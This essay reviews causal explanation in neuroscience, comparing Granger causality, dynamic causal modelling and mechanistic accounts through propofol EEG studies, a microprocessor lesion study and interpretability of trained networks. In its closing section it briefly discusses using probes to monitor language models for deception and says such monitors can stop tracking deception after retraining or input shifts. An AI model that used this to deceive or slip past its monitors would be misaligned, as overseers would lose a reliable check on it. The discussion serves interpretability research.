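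Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026) say in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry* that differential equations can capture mechanisms, whereas statistical models usually capture difference-making. Their example is the standard predator-prey equations, in which each term represents a process, such as the prey's reproduction, predation or the predators' deaths. They also say that many scientists want a mechanism when they ask a causal question but use a statistical model because it is easier to apply.

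The type of equation does not determine whether a model is mechanistic, though. In the two-region system, the equation for y is a regression, and it also correctly describes how the second region works. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues' argument depends on their own requirement that the terms have a basis in real processes, which a regression can also meet.

### The argument against statistical weights

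Critics who deny that statistical measures explain neural activity often rely on an argument of this form:

1. To explain an effect is to say what produces it.
2. A gain in prediction does not name a producer.
3. So a gain in prediction does not explain the effect.

The argument is valid, but requiring a producer is too strict. A neuron may fire because another neuron has stopped inhibiting it. The second neuron's silence explains the firing, even though nothing passes from it to the first. Craver's own list of the causal relations in mechanisms, which Colombo and Weinberger quote, includes allowance and prevention as well as production.

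*Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, an exchange in The Transmitter between the neuroscientists Kevin Mitchell and Peter Tse and the philosopher Aliya Rumana, includes another reason to reject the requirement. Mitchell distinguishes production causes, such as one neuron's spike triggering another's, from dependence causes, such as the arrangement of synapses that determines which inputs will make a neuron fire. Rumana thinks it can be misleading to call both causes, but her own example shows that structure can explain why something happens. People can stop a movement after their brain has begun to initiate it, and one proposal is that the stop signal takes a shorter pathway and overtakes the signal to move. On this proposal, the pathway's length explains why the stop signal arrives in time, even though the length produces no activity.

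A gain in prediction does not by itself identify a cause. In the example with a hidden common cause, the Granger value from x to y was positive although x had no effect on y. If a researcher has good reason to rule out common causes and to trust the regression, a positive value does identify x as a source of influence, but the identification then depends on those assumptions as much as on the number. In *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about methods that infer causes from patterns of statistical independence. They regard the rules behind these methods as modelling assumptions that cannot establish a cause.

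A defender might instead say that predictive power is itself explanatory power. Gervais, in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, calls this view "predictivism" and notes that it has a well-documented problem. A barometer reading, for example, helps predict rain but doesn't explain it.

The argument is better if it appeals to dependence instead of production. In this version, explaining an effect requires showing how it would change under an intervention on its cause. A Granger value doesn't show this, because systems with the same value can respond very differently to an intervention. Difference-making theorists can accept this version, but they would reject the original.

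It does not apply to every statistical weight. The regression coefficient c is also a product of statistical fitting, and in the two-region system it correctly gives the change in y one step after someone raises x by one unit. On Woodward's account, it therefore helps explain that change. But a regression also gives a weight of 0.5 in the system with the hidden common cause, where raising x has no effect. So whether a weight helps explain a change depends on whether the relationship holds under intervention. A researcher can't determine this from the size of the weight or the quality of the fit.

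Mechanists may object that correctly predicting interventions is still not enough for an explanation. Suppose someone had a complete table of how each neuron in the worm responds to the stimulation of every other neuron. The table would predict the result of every such experiment, but it would not show how the responses come about. A difference-making theorist can call the table a shallow explanation, because it predicts the effects of stimulating one neuron but not of stimulating two at once or cutting a connection. An account of how the signals combine would predict those effects too, so both sides have a reason to prefer it.

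### Narrow and broad uses of "mechanism"

The dispute is harder to follow because neuroscientists use "mechanism" in several senses. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, distinguish three:

- The narrow use refers to physical processes at a small scale, described in detail, such as the opening of ion channels.
- The broad use covers almost any causal system, including influences between distant brain regions.
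- The non-causal use covers relationships that are mathematical, or that hold between a thing and what it is made of.

Ross and Bassett place effective connectivity and dynamic causal models under the broad use of "mechanism", because these can show that one region influences another without showing the physical details. They say Granger causality provides information about prediction but not control, so presenting its results as mechanisms misleads people who want to change an outcome. Their later essay, *What are mechanisms?* (2024), summarizes the standard by describing causes as factors that can control, predict and explain their effects.

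The ambiguity matters in practice because journals and funders ask for mechanisms. Some US National Institute of Mental Health grant schemes accept only "mechanistic" clinical trials, but the official definition includes any trial designed to understand a biological or behavioural process. Ross and Bassett describe reviewers and authors arguing over whether a paper offers "mechanistic insight" while meaning different things by the phrase. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2023) finds that researchers apply the term to correlations as well as proven causes, and to small effects as well as large ones.

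Ross and Bassett recommend that researchers say which sense of "mechanism" they intend. They favour the narrow sense, since the word adds nothing if it only means "causal system". They would reserve it for one type of causal system so that others, such as pathways and circuits, can count as explanatory under their own names. This does not commit them to the view that small-scale detail always explains best. In their usage, a dynamic causal model of two brain regions would not describe a mechanism, but it could still be explanatory if correct.

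Ross and Bassett's objection to the non-causal use of "mechanism" creates a difficulty for Craver's account. In that account, a mechanism's parts affect one another causally, but together they make up the behaviour rather than cause it. A researcher who cites a mechanism in Craver's sense is therefore partly making a claim about composition, which Ross and Bassett want to keep separate from causation.

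Philip Tseng and Tony Cheng responded with a letter, *Causal prominence for neuroscience*. In *Reply to 'Causal prominence for neuroscience'*, Ross and Bassett (2024) wrote that Tseng and Cheng largely agreed with them about the problems and suggested ways for the field to move forward. Neither side therefore challenged the claim that researchers use the word inconsistently.

### Frogs that predict and frogs that detect

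Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal reductionism and causal structures* that people who know a system's mechanism completely can also confuse prediction with causation. They reject causal reductionism, the view that once researchers have found the cause of each neuron's firing, there are no further causes to find.

They use simulated animals called frogs. The frogs eat two kinds of small bug, left-bugs and right-bugs, and must escape from super-bugs, which consist of a left-bug and a right-bug joined together. One species has a separate neuron for detecting each of the three. A second species has only the left-bug and right-bug neurons, and when a super-bug appears, both fire and the frog jumps over it. A reductionist would argue as follows:

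1. In the second species, the left side of the super-bug causes one neuron to fire, and the right side causes the other to fire.
2. The states of the two neurons are enough to predict the jump.
3. So the super-bug as a whole is not a cause of anything in this frog's brain.

Grasso and colleagues accept that the two neurons are enough for prediction but reject the conclusion. They think it absurd to count the super-bug as a cause in one species and not the other, since both detect super-bugs and escape from them. They treat the two neurons as a joint mechanism with a cause of its own.

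To test whether a group of neurons forms such a mechanism, they calculate a quantity called α. In the model, they divide the group into separate parts in the way that makes the least difference, then measure how much less probable the group's cause or effect becomes. For the second species, α is above zero. They compare this species with two half-frogs, each with a single neuron, that happen to sit side by side in front of a super-bug. Each jumps sideways after its own supposed prey, and both escape by luck. For the pair, α is zero because the two animals are independent, so dividing them doesn't change the probability.

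An ordinary intervention test counts the super-bug as a cause in the second species, because replacing it with a left-bug changes the jump. But the same replacement also changes what the pair of half-frogs does. The measure therefore adds a distinction that this test misses, between one animal with a joint mechanism and two animals acting separately.

It is less clear whether that distinction amounts to an additional cause. In another example from Grasso and colleagues, unit C fires when its inputs B and D are equal, and unit E copies D. If C and E both fire, D must have been on because E fired, and B must have been on too because C fired. Grasso and colleagues count "both on" as an irreducible cause of the joint firing, because neither unit's firing alone requires it. A reductionist can reply that combining the two separate facts gives the same answer. Grasso and colleagues hold that deriving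 a joint state from its parts is different from finding its cause, but this defence relies on their definition of a cause, which they base on the principles of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Someone who rejects those principles has little reason to accept the extra causes.

The measure is also hard to apply to a real brain. A complete analysis requires perturbing groups of units in every possible way, and 302 neurons with only two states each have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ joint states. Each unit must also have a finite number of distinct states, and the choice of states affects the result, so a researcher has to choose a level of description before reporting how strong a cause is. In one example from Grasso and colleagues, merging three levels of activity into two raised α from 0.28 to 0.41. They present this as evidence that a coarser description can sometimes capture a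 stronger cause.

### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Researchers can compare a proposed explanation of an engineered system with the correct one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors, to produce a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treating each game as a behaviour.

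"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes "lesioning" a simulated microprocessor's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checking whether the system still drew the first frame of each of three games. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The rest had no effect. Transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that many programs use, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude from these results that some of the 186 were specific to Donkey Kong.

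Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, describes a similar problem in a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display faults share damage to the video card. She learns that the card is necessary for the display, but not how it works.

The lesions are a problem for both accounts of explanation. They are real interventions, so Donkey Kong's dependence on a given transistor is causal. The transistor probably passes Craver's test as well, since jamming it stops the game and running the game presumably changes its activity. But neither result shows what the transistor contributes.

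Jonas and Kording then divided the chip into regions and averaged the transistor switching in each to imitate a local field potential. They applied conditional Granger causality to five regions. Two were parts of the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The other three contained the status bits, which record the results of operations; the registers, which are small stores of data; and the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic.

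The analysis correctly identified some influences, including those from the decoder to the status bits and from the registers to the accumulator. In Donkey Kong, it also found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In Pitfall, it found no influence from the accumulator to the registers, although the chip's design includes one. This may be less of an error than it seems, because a connection that carried little traffic during the recording would add little to a prediction.

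Even a complete and correct set of arrows would not have explained the chip in the way engineering students learn to. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and might then send the contents of two registers to a circuit that adds them. Engineers can explain the adding circuit in terms of logic gates, and the gates in terms of transistors. An arrow from the registers to the accumulator shows that the registers affect the accumulator, but not that the chip is adding.

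The successful explanation uses the numbers in the registers as variables, rather than the states of single transistors. If the registers contain 2 and 3, the circuit returns 5, and changing the 2 to a 4 makes it return 7. This dependence holds in every game, whereas the dependence on a "Donkey Kong transistor" holds in only one. The explanation meets Woodward's criterion because it predicts the results of many interventions, and it meets the mechanists' criterion because engineers can identify the parts that carry out the addition. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and could intervene on any transistor, but their methods did not lead them to look for numbers and sums. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

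Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, called the comparison between brain and chip "provocative, but misleading" in the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The article points out that brains vary in how they respond to the same situation and have far more redundancy than a chip. Jonas and Kording agree that their results may not generalise to brains, but answer that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no hidden variables.

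Their answer is persuasive for lesions, because redundancy can hide a brain region's contribution. It is weaker for Granger causality, because a deterministic chip has no random variation of its own for the method to use and may therefore be an unusually difficult case.

The choice of behaviour also limited what the lesions could reveal. The simulation covered only the start-up of each game, which uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

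## Whether the two approaches can be reconciled

Researchers often apply Granger causality and DCM to the same kinds of recording, and several have proposed ways to combine them. The simplest is to use Granger causality to detect dependence between signals and DCM to test hypotheses about its source. Another is to link them mathematically, since anyone with a complete generative model can calculate the Granger values it implies. Hybrid models combine elements of both approaches. These proposals should be assessed separately, because two methods can work well in sequence without measuring the same thing.

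### A division of labour, tested on anaesthesia

Friston and colleagues argued in their 2013 review that Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling (DCM) have complementary aims. They hoped that Granger causality, which needs no prior model of the circuit, might supply candidate models to compare using DCM.

They illustrated the proposal with two studies of propofol, a common anaesthetic. Both studies re-analysed EEG from the same experiment and focused on the same two regions, one at the front of the brain (around the anterior cingulate cortex) and one at the back (around the posterior cingulate cortex).

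Barrett, Murphy and colleagues (2012), in *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia*, compared recordings of seven people awake and unconscious. They cut the recordings into two-second segments because the signals' statistical properties drifted over longer periods. They estimated the Granger value that chance alone would produce by pairing front and back segments from different moments, then subtracted this estimate from the real values.

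Granger values tended to rise in both directions when people lost consciousness. The most consistent change was in the front-to-back gamma band (here 25 to 40 Hz), where the value rose in six of the seven people, although three of those rises met only the most lenient of the study's criteria. From back to front, the gamma value rose in two people and fell in one.

Boly, Moran and colleagues (2012), in *Connectivity Changes Underlying Spectral EEG Changes during Propofol-Induced Loss of Consciousness*, applied DCM to recordings from eight people and added a stage of mild sedation, in which people still respond to commands but slowly. They compared three models. The first contained only the two cortical regions, connected in both directions. The second added a hidden thalamic source connected to both regions, and the third gave each region its own thalamic source. They did not record from the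 thalamus, so they had to infer its activity from the cortical recordings.

Of the three models, the one with one shared thalamic source was the most probable, at 92%. In that model, the thalamus became more excitable under mild sedation and stayed that way when people lost consciousness, while front-to-back coupling held steady under sedation and fell with loss of consciousness. The hidden source therefore let Boly and colleagues explain the fast rhythms, which appear early, separately from the loss of consciousness. The fall in front-to-back coupling did not depend on that source, since it also occurred in the model without a thalamus.

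From front to back, the Granger values mostly rose while the coupling parameter fell. The thalamus could explain the difference. If it sends a stronger fast rhythm to both regions, it acts as a hidden common cause, like region z in the earlier example, and can raise the Granger values between them even if neither region influences the other more. Barrett and colleagues warned that unmeasured common sources could have affected their results. If this explanation is right, Granger values should also rise under mild sedation, when the thalamus was already more excitable, but Barrett and colleagues compared only wakefulness and unconsciousness.

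Stronger activity in the sending region is another possible explanation, since gamma power rose in both regions. Barrett and colleagues reply that changes in power cannot distort Granger values, because rescaling a signal changes both prediction errors by the same factor. That is true if the whole signal grows, but if the sender's fluctuations grow relative to the receiver's own noise, the Granger value rises with no change in coupling, as it did in the two-region system when v went from 1 to 4.

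Later evidence makes the Granger result look less general. In *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information*, Pullon, Yan and colleagues (2020) gave propofol slowly to 16 adults and found that Granger values across many EEG channels fell abruptly around the point where people stopped responding. The largest change was in the slow delta band, where the median dropped from 0.15 to 0.06. Differences between the studies could account for the opposite results. Pullon and colleagues analysed channels across the head instead of two regions, and their participants performed tasks while awake.

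Some independent evidence supports a fall in front-to-back influence. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a 2026 review of brain imaging around surgery, describes recordings from inside the cortex in which propofol disrupted the normal relationship between top-down and bottom-up signals. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* reports that directly stimulating the thalamus reversed unconsciousness. This shows that thalamic activity can affect consciousness under propofol, but not that Boly and colleagues identified the right connections.

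The division of labour is a reasonable way to organise research, but the propofol studies did not follow it. Boly and colleagues took the idea of a thalamic source from earlier work on anaesthesia, and a Granger analysis of two cortical signals could not have suggested it. Detecting a dependence shows that there is something to explain, but it can suggest the wrong explanation. Someone guided by the Granger values would probably have started with a model in which front-to-back coupling increased.

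### From a generative model to a Granger value

A formal link between the methods would show whether a given coupling and a given Granger value are compatible. Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014), in *Granger causality revisited*, derived one. They start from a generative model of the usual form:

dx/dt = f(x, θ) + ξ(t)

recording = g(x, θ) + w(t)

The function f describes how the hidden states x change, g describes how they produce the recording, and θ stands for the parameters. The random fluctuations ξ(t) affect the hidden states and so spread through the network. The measurement noise w(t) affects only the recording. The derivation then has three steps:

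1. The parameters determine the response kernels. A kernel describes how a recorded signal changes over time after a brief pulse to one of the hidden states. In the two-region system, the kernel from x to y is the series c, ac, a²c and so on, found earlier by raising x for a single step.
2. The kernels, together with the size and frequency content of the fluctuations and noise, determine the cross-spectra. These give the power of each signal at each frequency and the extent to which the signals vary together.
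3. The cross-spectra determine how well the best linear forecast can do, with and without the other signal's past, and therefore the Granger value.

The result is an expected value, meaning the one that an analyst would get from an unlimited recording.

Friston and colleagues say that once the parameters have been mapped to these statistics, "there is no return". Different parameters can produce the same kernels, as in the earlier example of coupling and instrument gain. The last step loses more information because it reduces whole spectra to a single value, and different combinations of c and v can produce the same value. DCM can infer parameters from spectra only because the researcher supplies a specific model and priors.

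Researchers could use the derivation to check the propofol results against each other. Boly and colleagues fitted their models to the cross-spectra of the two cortical regions, so the Granger values that the fitted models imply can be calculated for each state. If the implied front-to-back value rises as the coupling falls, the two studies agree. If it doesn't, the models don't capture some feature of the recordings. Agreement would not be further evidence for the thalamic wiring, because any model that reproduces the cross-spectra exactly also reproduces the linear Granger values.

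### Slow decay, noise and the proposed repair

Friston and colleagues then tested ordinary Granger analysis on a simulated pair of brain sources. Each source contained four cell populations, and a single connection ran forward from the first source to the second. When measurement noise was low, the Granger values correctly showed a forward influence, strongest in the gamma range, and no backward influence. Strengthening the forward connection raised only the forward value.

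Making the cells respond more steeply to their input caused the method to fail, because disturbances then took longer to die away. The regression used 16 past values at 256 samples per second, which covers a sixteenth of a second. Because the disturbances lasted longer than that, the regression could not represent their effects properly, and a false backward influence appeared in the gamma range. Adding more past values helps less and less as the system approaches instability. Calculating Granger values directly from the cross-spectra, without a regression of fixed length, avoided the error.

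Neither version was reliable under substantial measurement noise, which lowered the forward value and created a false backward one. In the earlier two-region example, x changes slowly, carrying forward 0.9 of its previous value, and has a total variance of 1. Without measurement noise, the Granger value from x to y is 0.36 and the value from y to x is zero. Adding measurement noise of variance 1 to the recording of x lowers the forward value to 0.13, because the recorded x is a poorer guide to the real one. It also raises the backward value to 0.02, because y contains a second, independent trace of x's past, which helps to separate x from the noise. The past of y therefore improves the forecast of x even though y does not influence x.

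The proposed repair is to fit a dynamic causal model first. The model has separate terms for fluctuations and measurement noise, so the researcher can estimate both, set the measurement noise to zero and calculate the Granger values that a noise-free recording would have given. In the simulation, this recovered the true forward values almost exactly and removed the false backward ones.

The test was easy because the fitted model had the same form as the simulated system, and the data were the system's expected cross-spectra instead of estimates from a finite recording. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right model for a real brain, and that their solution replaces the problems of Granger causality with those of DCM. They also say that the damaging noise levels were higher than those in typical electrical recordings, especially recordings from electrodes in the tissue,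 so their solution may often be unnecessary for such data.

Friston and colleagues argue that it is useful to calculate Granger values from the couplings even after estimating them, because the values express the couplings' consequences as a flow of information. This connects the two methods unequally, because the Granger value becomes a summary of a fitted dynamic causal model and is only as trustworthy as that model.

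### Hybrid models

Hybrid methods fix part of the model in advance and estimate the rest from data. They differ in which parts they fix, and therefore in what evidence could show that they are right.

| Method | Assumed in advance | Learned from the recordings | What would validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space Granger causality | Linear, stationary dynamics with a finite number of hidden states | The equations, and from them the Granger values | Accurate forecasts of new recordings |
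| Equations with learned terms | Some of the equations, and which variables the learned term can use | Unknown parameters and the learned term | Correct predictions of interventions on the known part |
| Learned simulator | Recorded histories that contain the relevant influences | The whole rule that turns past states into future ones | Agreement between simulated and real interventions |

Measurement noise, filtering and slow sampling can turn a process that a short regression describes exactly into one that needs infinitely many past values. In *Granger causality for state space models*, Barnett and Seth (2015) avoid needing an infinite regression by fitting a linear model with hidden states, which can represent the altered process exactly. They then remove the source signal from the observation equation and calculate how much the forecast worsens, without fitting a second model. In simulations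 of filtered signals, their method gave less biased estimates and had more power to detect real effects than ordinary regression.

This method resembles DCM because it includes hidden states, and Friston and colleagues cited such methods in 2013 as a sign that the two approaches might be converging. But Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, points out that the resulting values still describe the recorded signals. In the noisy example above, the method would estimate 0.13 and 0.02 more accurately than a regression would. To get 0.36 and zero, the researcher has to use the fitted equations for the hidden states instead.

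Reading a wiring diagram from those equations needs further assumptions. Suppose two hidden populations have no connection, and one retains 0.9 of its activity at each step and the other 0.5. A researcher could instead describe the system by their sum s and difference d:

s(t) = 0.7·s(t−1) + 0.2·d(t−1) + noise

d(t) = 0.2·s(t−1) + 0.7·d(t−1) + noise

These equations contain influences in both directions, yet with a suitably adjusted observation equation they produce exactly the same recordings. Elvira explains that the ambiguity disappears if the researcher knows how each hidden state contributes to the recording and has at least as many signals as hidden states. With fewer signals, the researcher needs other restrictions, such as ruling out physically impossible connections. Preferring models with few connections selects one of the equivalent descriptions but does not show that it is the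 true one.

With enough prior knowledge, the hidden-state approach can succeed where Granger causality gives false results. Elvira simulated a chain of five nodes, each driving the next, and hid the third. Conditional Granger causality found the two direct connections between recorded neighbours but also reported three that did not exist. More data strengthened the apparent evidence for false connections. The test statistic for the one from the second node to the fourth rose from 19 with 2,000 samples to 800 with 50,000. GraphEM, a hidden-state method that Elvira helped develop, recovered the full chain, including the hidden node, when it was given the correct number of nodes and which of them were recorded. When the number was set to four, it could not recover the hidden node.

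**Equations with learned terms.** El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Universal differential equations as a unifying modeling language for neuroscience*, propose keeping the parts of a model that researchers understand and using a neural network for the rest. One of their examples is the Kuramoto model, which describes brain regions as oscillators that pull each other into step. The standard version treats the regions as more alike than they are, so they add a learned correction:

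rate of change of phase = natural frequency + pull from the other regions + learned correction

Fitting estimates the frequencies, the coupling strength and the correction together, so the correction may account for activity that the coupling actually causes. For example, if the simple DCM equation dx₂/dt = −x₂ + c·x₁ gains a learned term that can depend on x₁, a coupling of 0.5 with a learned term of zero predicts the same activity as a coupling of zero with a learned term of 0.5·x₁. The fit cannot distinguish them, so c no longer has a definite meaning.

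van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, show that choosing the inputs of a learned term by how well they fit can even reverse a predicted effect. In their simulated data, a higher dose of a drug lowers blood pressure. One recorded variable has no effect on either dose or pressure, but it shares an unrecorded cause with each of them. Including it gave the best fit of all the sets of inputs they compared, and the resulting model predicted that raising the dose would raise the pressure. A model with a worse fit and the right inputs correctly predicted a fall.

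One recommendation is to fit many models that match the data equally well and report the range of their predictions for a planned intervention. If the predictions differ widely, the data are not enough to determine the intervention's effect, and the experiment is worth doing. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data are enough, because all the models may share the same wrong wiring.

Researchers can also derive the population equations from models of single neurons instead of learning them. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) review a family of models derived this way in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*. These models keep adjustable terms for the speed of excitatory and inhibitory synapses, so they can represent a drug like propofol, which strengthens inhibition, at roughly the point where it acts. But a match with whole-brain recordings does not identify a unique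 molecular cause, and every simplification between neurons and brain regions could introduce errors. Bossard and colleagues therefore want researchers to validate each link between levels separately, and to judge a model partly by which interventions it can still represent.

Chen and colleagues checked that interventions in their learned simulator and in the original chaotic equations had consistent effects, which is the right kind of validation. The same check in a brain would require real stimulation, as in the mouse experiments that Sourmpis and colleagues used.

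Two details of the benchmark make its perfect scores less reassuring for neuroscience. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off for drawing a connection in their diagrams after seeing the benchmark results, although their scores for separating real from absent connections did not depend on a single cut-off. More seriously, the separation got worse as they added noise to the observations, and measurement noise is one of the main reasons to model hidden activity.

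### The disagreement that remains

A sceptic can accept the mathematical bridge and the value of hybrid models and still deny that the two approaches have been reconciled:

1. If an unrecorded thalamus produces all of the predictive gain between two cortical regions, the Granger value is still correct as a measure of prediction.
2. If an unrecorded thalamus produces all of the apparent coupling between the regions, the coupling parameter is wrong, because neither region influences the other.
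3. The same arrow between the same regions can therefore be a correct result in one analysis and a mistake in the other.
4. Better estimation cannot remove this difference, because it concerns what the number is supposed to represent.

The sceptic can add that the two camps have reason to worry about different errors. In another of Elvira's simulations, all five nodes of the chain were visible but the recordings were short and noisy. At the highest noise level, Granger causality found 38% of the true connections, and 94% of those it reported were true. GraphEM, which models the noise, found every true connection, but 69% of those it reported were false. A stricter cut-off would have removed some of the false ones. The data don't determine which result to prefer. Someone who can test only a few connections by stimulation might prefer Granger causality's, while someone who wants to be sure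 of including every possible route for a seizure might prefer GraphEM's.

The best reply is that the two methods make compatible claims, so they do not contradict each other. Suppose researchers stimulate the front region before and after a person loses consciousness and record the response at the back. The model of Boly and colleagues predicts that the direct front-to-back influence will be weaker afterwards. A Granger value alone does not predict the result of any intervention, so the rise in Granger values does not conflict with this prediction, and both findings can be true of the same brain. What the researcher should report depends on the question, and stating the question in advance also settles which errors matter more.

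This reply succeeds, but it requires users of Granger causality to stop presenting Granger values as evidence of how one region affects another, unless they can defend the extra assumptions. Barnett and colleagues already accept this restriction, but many users do not. Pullon and colleagues, for example, describe the fall in their Granger values as a loss of "effective connectivity".

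## Trained networks: known equations and fitted replacement models

Neuroscientists fit models to recordings because nobody has the brain's equations. Researchers who study artificial neural networks start with all the equations, so they can see how much the equations alone explain.

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. For a unit with two inputs,

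h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here h is the unit's activation, w₁ and w₂ are its weights, and b is a constant. One common choice of f, the rectifier, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0, inputs of 3 and 1 produce an activation of 5, and inputs of 1 and 3 produce zero. Each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer produces the output. During training, a program adjusts the weights in many small steps that reduce the network's errors on examples. The weights then stay fixed while the network is in use.

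Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It keeps a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, and each layer updates these lists. Attention blocks move information from one token's list to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks update each list separately, using units that researchers call neurons. The block multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream.

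### Whether the weights explain the behaviour

Because anyone with the files can read and change every number in a network, a short argument suggests itself:

1. The weights, with the rules for applying them, determine the network's output for every input and after every change to its units.
2. Anything that determines the answers to all these "what if" questions is a causal explanation of the network's behaviour.
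3. So the weights are a causal explanation of the network's behaviour.

The first premise is true of a finished network. Language models often pick each token at random, but the weights determine the probabilities. The second premise relies on Woodward's view that an explanation is better the more questions it answers about what would happen if something were different. A network's weights do well by that standard because, unlike the table of worm responses, they cover cutting connections and changing several units at once.

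Yet few researchers would say that downloading a network is enough to understand it. Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's internal workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article.

One objection is that the weights contain too much irrelevant detail. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in an open language model to zero. The model's loss, its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Other detail makes no difference to any output. Reordering the 10 units of a layer, along with their connections, gives 3,628,800 lists of weights that all produce the same outputs. If the units use the rectifier, doubling a unit's incoming weights and its constant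 while halving its outgoing weights also leaves every output unchanged.

A defender can reply that details irrelevant to one input matter for another, and that an explanation with unnecessary parts is still an explanation. That is a fair reply if the complaint is only about length. But someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer must do further work to find out which weights mattered.

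The objection that the weights are at the wrong level is stronger. Engineers explain an adding circuit in a microprocessor by the numbers in its registers, and that explanation applies to any chip that adds. Similarly, "this network adds its two inputs" would remain true of a retrained network with entirely different weights. The defender can reply that the weights determine this fact too, since anyone can calculate the sum from the activations. But the weights don't show which quantity to calculate, so a researcher has to think of the sum first and then check it.

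Critics can also object that the weights don't explain why training produced them. The usual reply is that this is a separate question, just as someone can explain how a lock works without knowing who made it. That reply works for questions about the finished network. But whether the network would still have made a particular mistake if its training data had been different is also a question about its behaviour, and knowing the weights isn't enough to answer it. The first premise therefore holds only for changes made after training.

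How much the argument proves depends on what an explanation has to do. If the answers only need to follow from the weights, the conclusion is true, but a person has to run the network to get each answer, which they could do without understanding how it works. If an explanation has to let people work out what would happen without rerunning the network, the second premise is false, because the weights can determine every answer without giving anyone that ability.

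### Why prediction-based measures fail

In the two-region system, the Granger value from x to y was ln(1 + c²v), which falls to zero when x has no random variation of its own. The units of a deterministic network have no such variation, because the input determines each unit's value.

Consider a network whose input u is 1 or −1 at random. Two units copy the input, so h₁ = u and h₂ = u, and the output is

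y = 3·h₁ + 0·h₂

A predictor that has the input and can calculate any function of it already predicts y perfectly, so adding h₁ cannot help. The residual variances with and without h₁ are both zero, so the Granger ratio is 0/0 and the transfer entropy is zero. But h₁ does affect the output. If u is 1 and a researcher sets h₁ to −1, y changes from 3 to −3.

Withholding the input from the predictor causes a different error. Now h₁ and h₂ each predict y perfectly, so they get the same score, although changing h₂ has no effect.

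Restricting the predictor doesn't help either. Suppose that u can be any number, the output is |u|, the absolute value of u, and the predictor can use only linear functions of u. Adding a unit that computes |u| to the predictor's inputs will greatly improve the prediction, because the predictor could not calculate |u| itself. A unit that computes |u| but has no connection to the output would produce the same improvement.

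A researcher could make the units vary by adding independent random noise to each one. In the example, the noise in h₁ would then help to predict y and the noise in h₂ would not, which would correctly identify h₁ as the unit that matters. However, the method would work only because adding noise is an intervention.

### Reading information and using it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. Probes are usually linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a fitted number, add the results, and classify the input by whether the total exceeds a threshold. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the property.

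Recovering information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. In the example with two copies of the input, a probe on h₂ recovers u perfectly, although the output does not depend on h₂.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who monitors a model for deception needs a reliable signal, and a by-product of the computation can provide one, though it may stop tracking deception when the inputs change or the model is retrained. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* adds that more elaborate maps of a network's features generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies.

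To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to change the network or its input and measure the effect. In an early test, DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, including some that were easy to interpret because they responded to one class of picture, such as cats. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), deleting these neurons made little difference to performance. The result shows that being easy to interpret is poor evidence that a neuron is important. It does not show that the network ignored these neurons, because others may have carried the same information.

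OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a map of one image classifier's activations, which suggested that the network distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food around them, particularly noodles. When the researchers added noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan, the network misclassified the pan as a wok 45% of the time, which showed that its answer depended on the noodles. The researchers changed the picture rather than the activations directly, so the test didn't show which units were responsible.

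The same parts of a network can rank differently depending on whether they are judged by what can be read from them or by how they influence the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared single neurons with methods that need training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But adding a neuron's fixed vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

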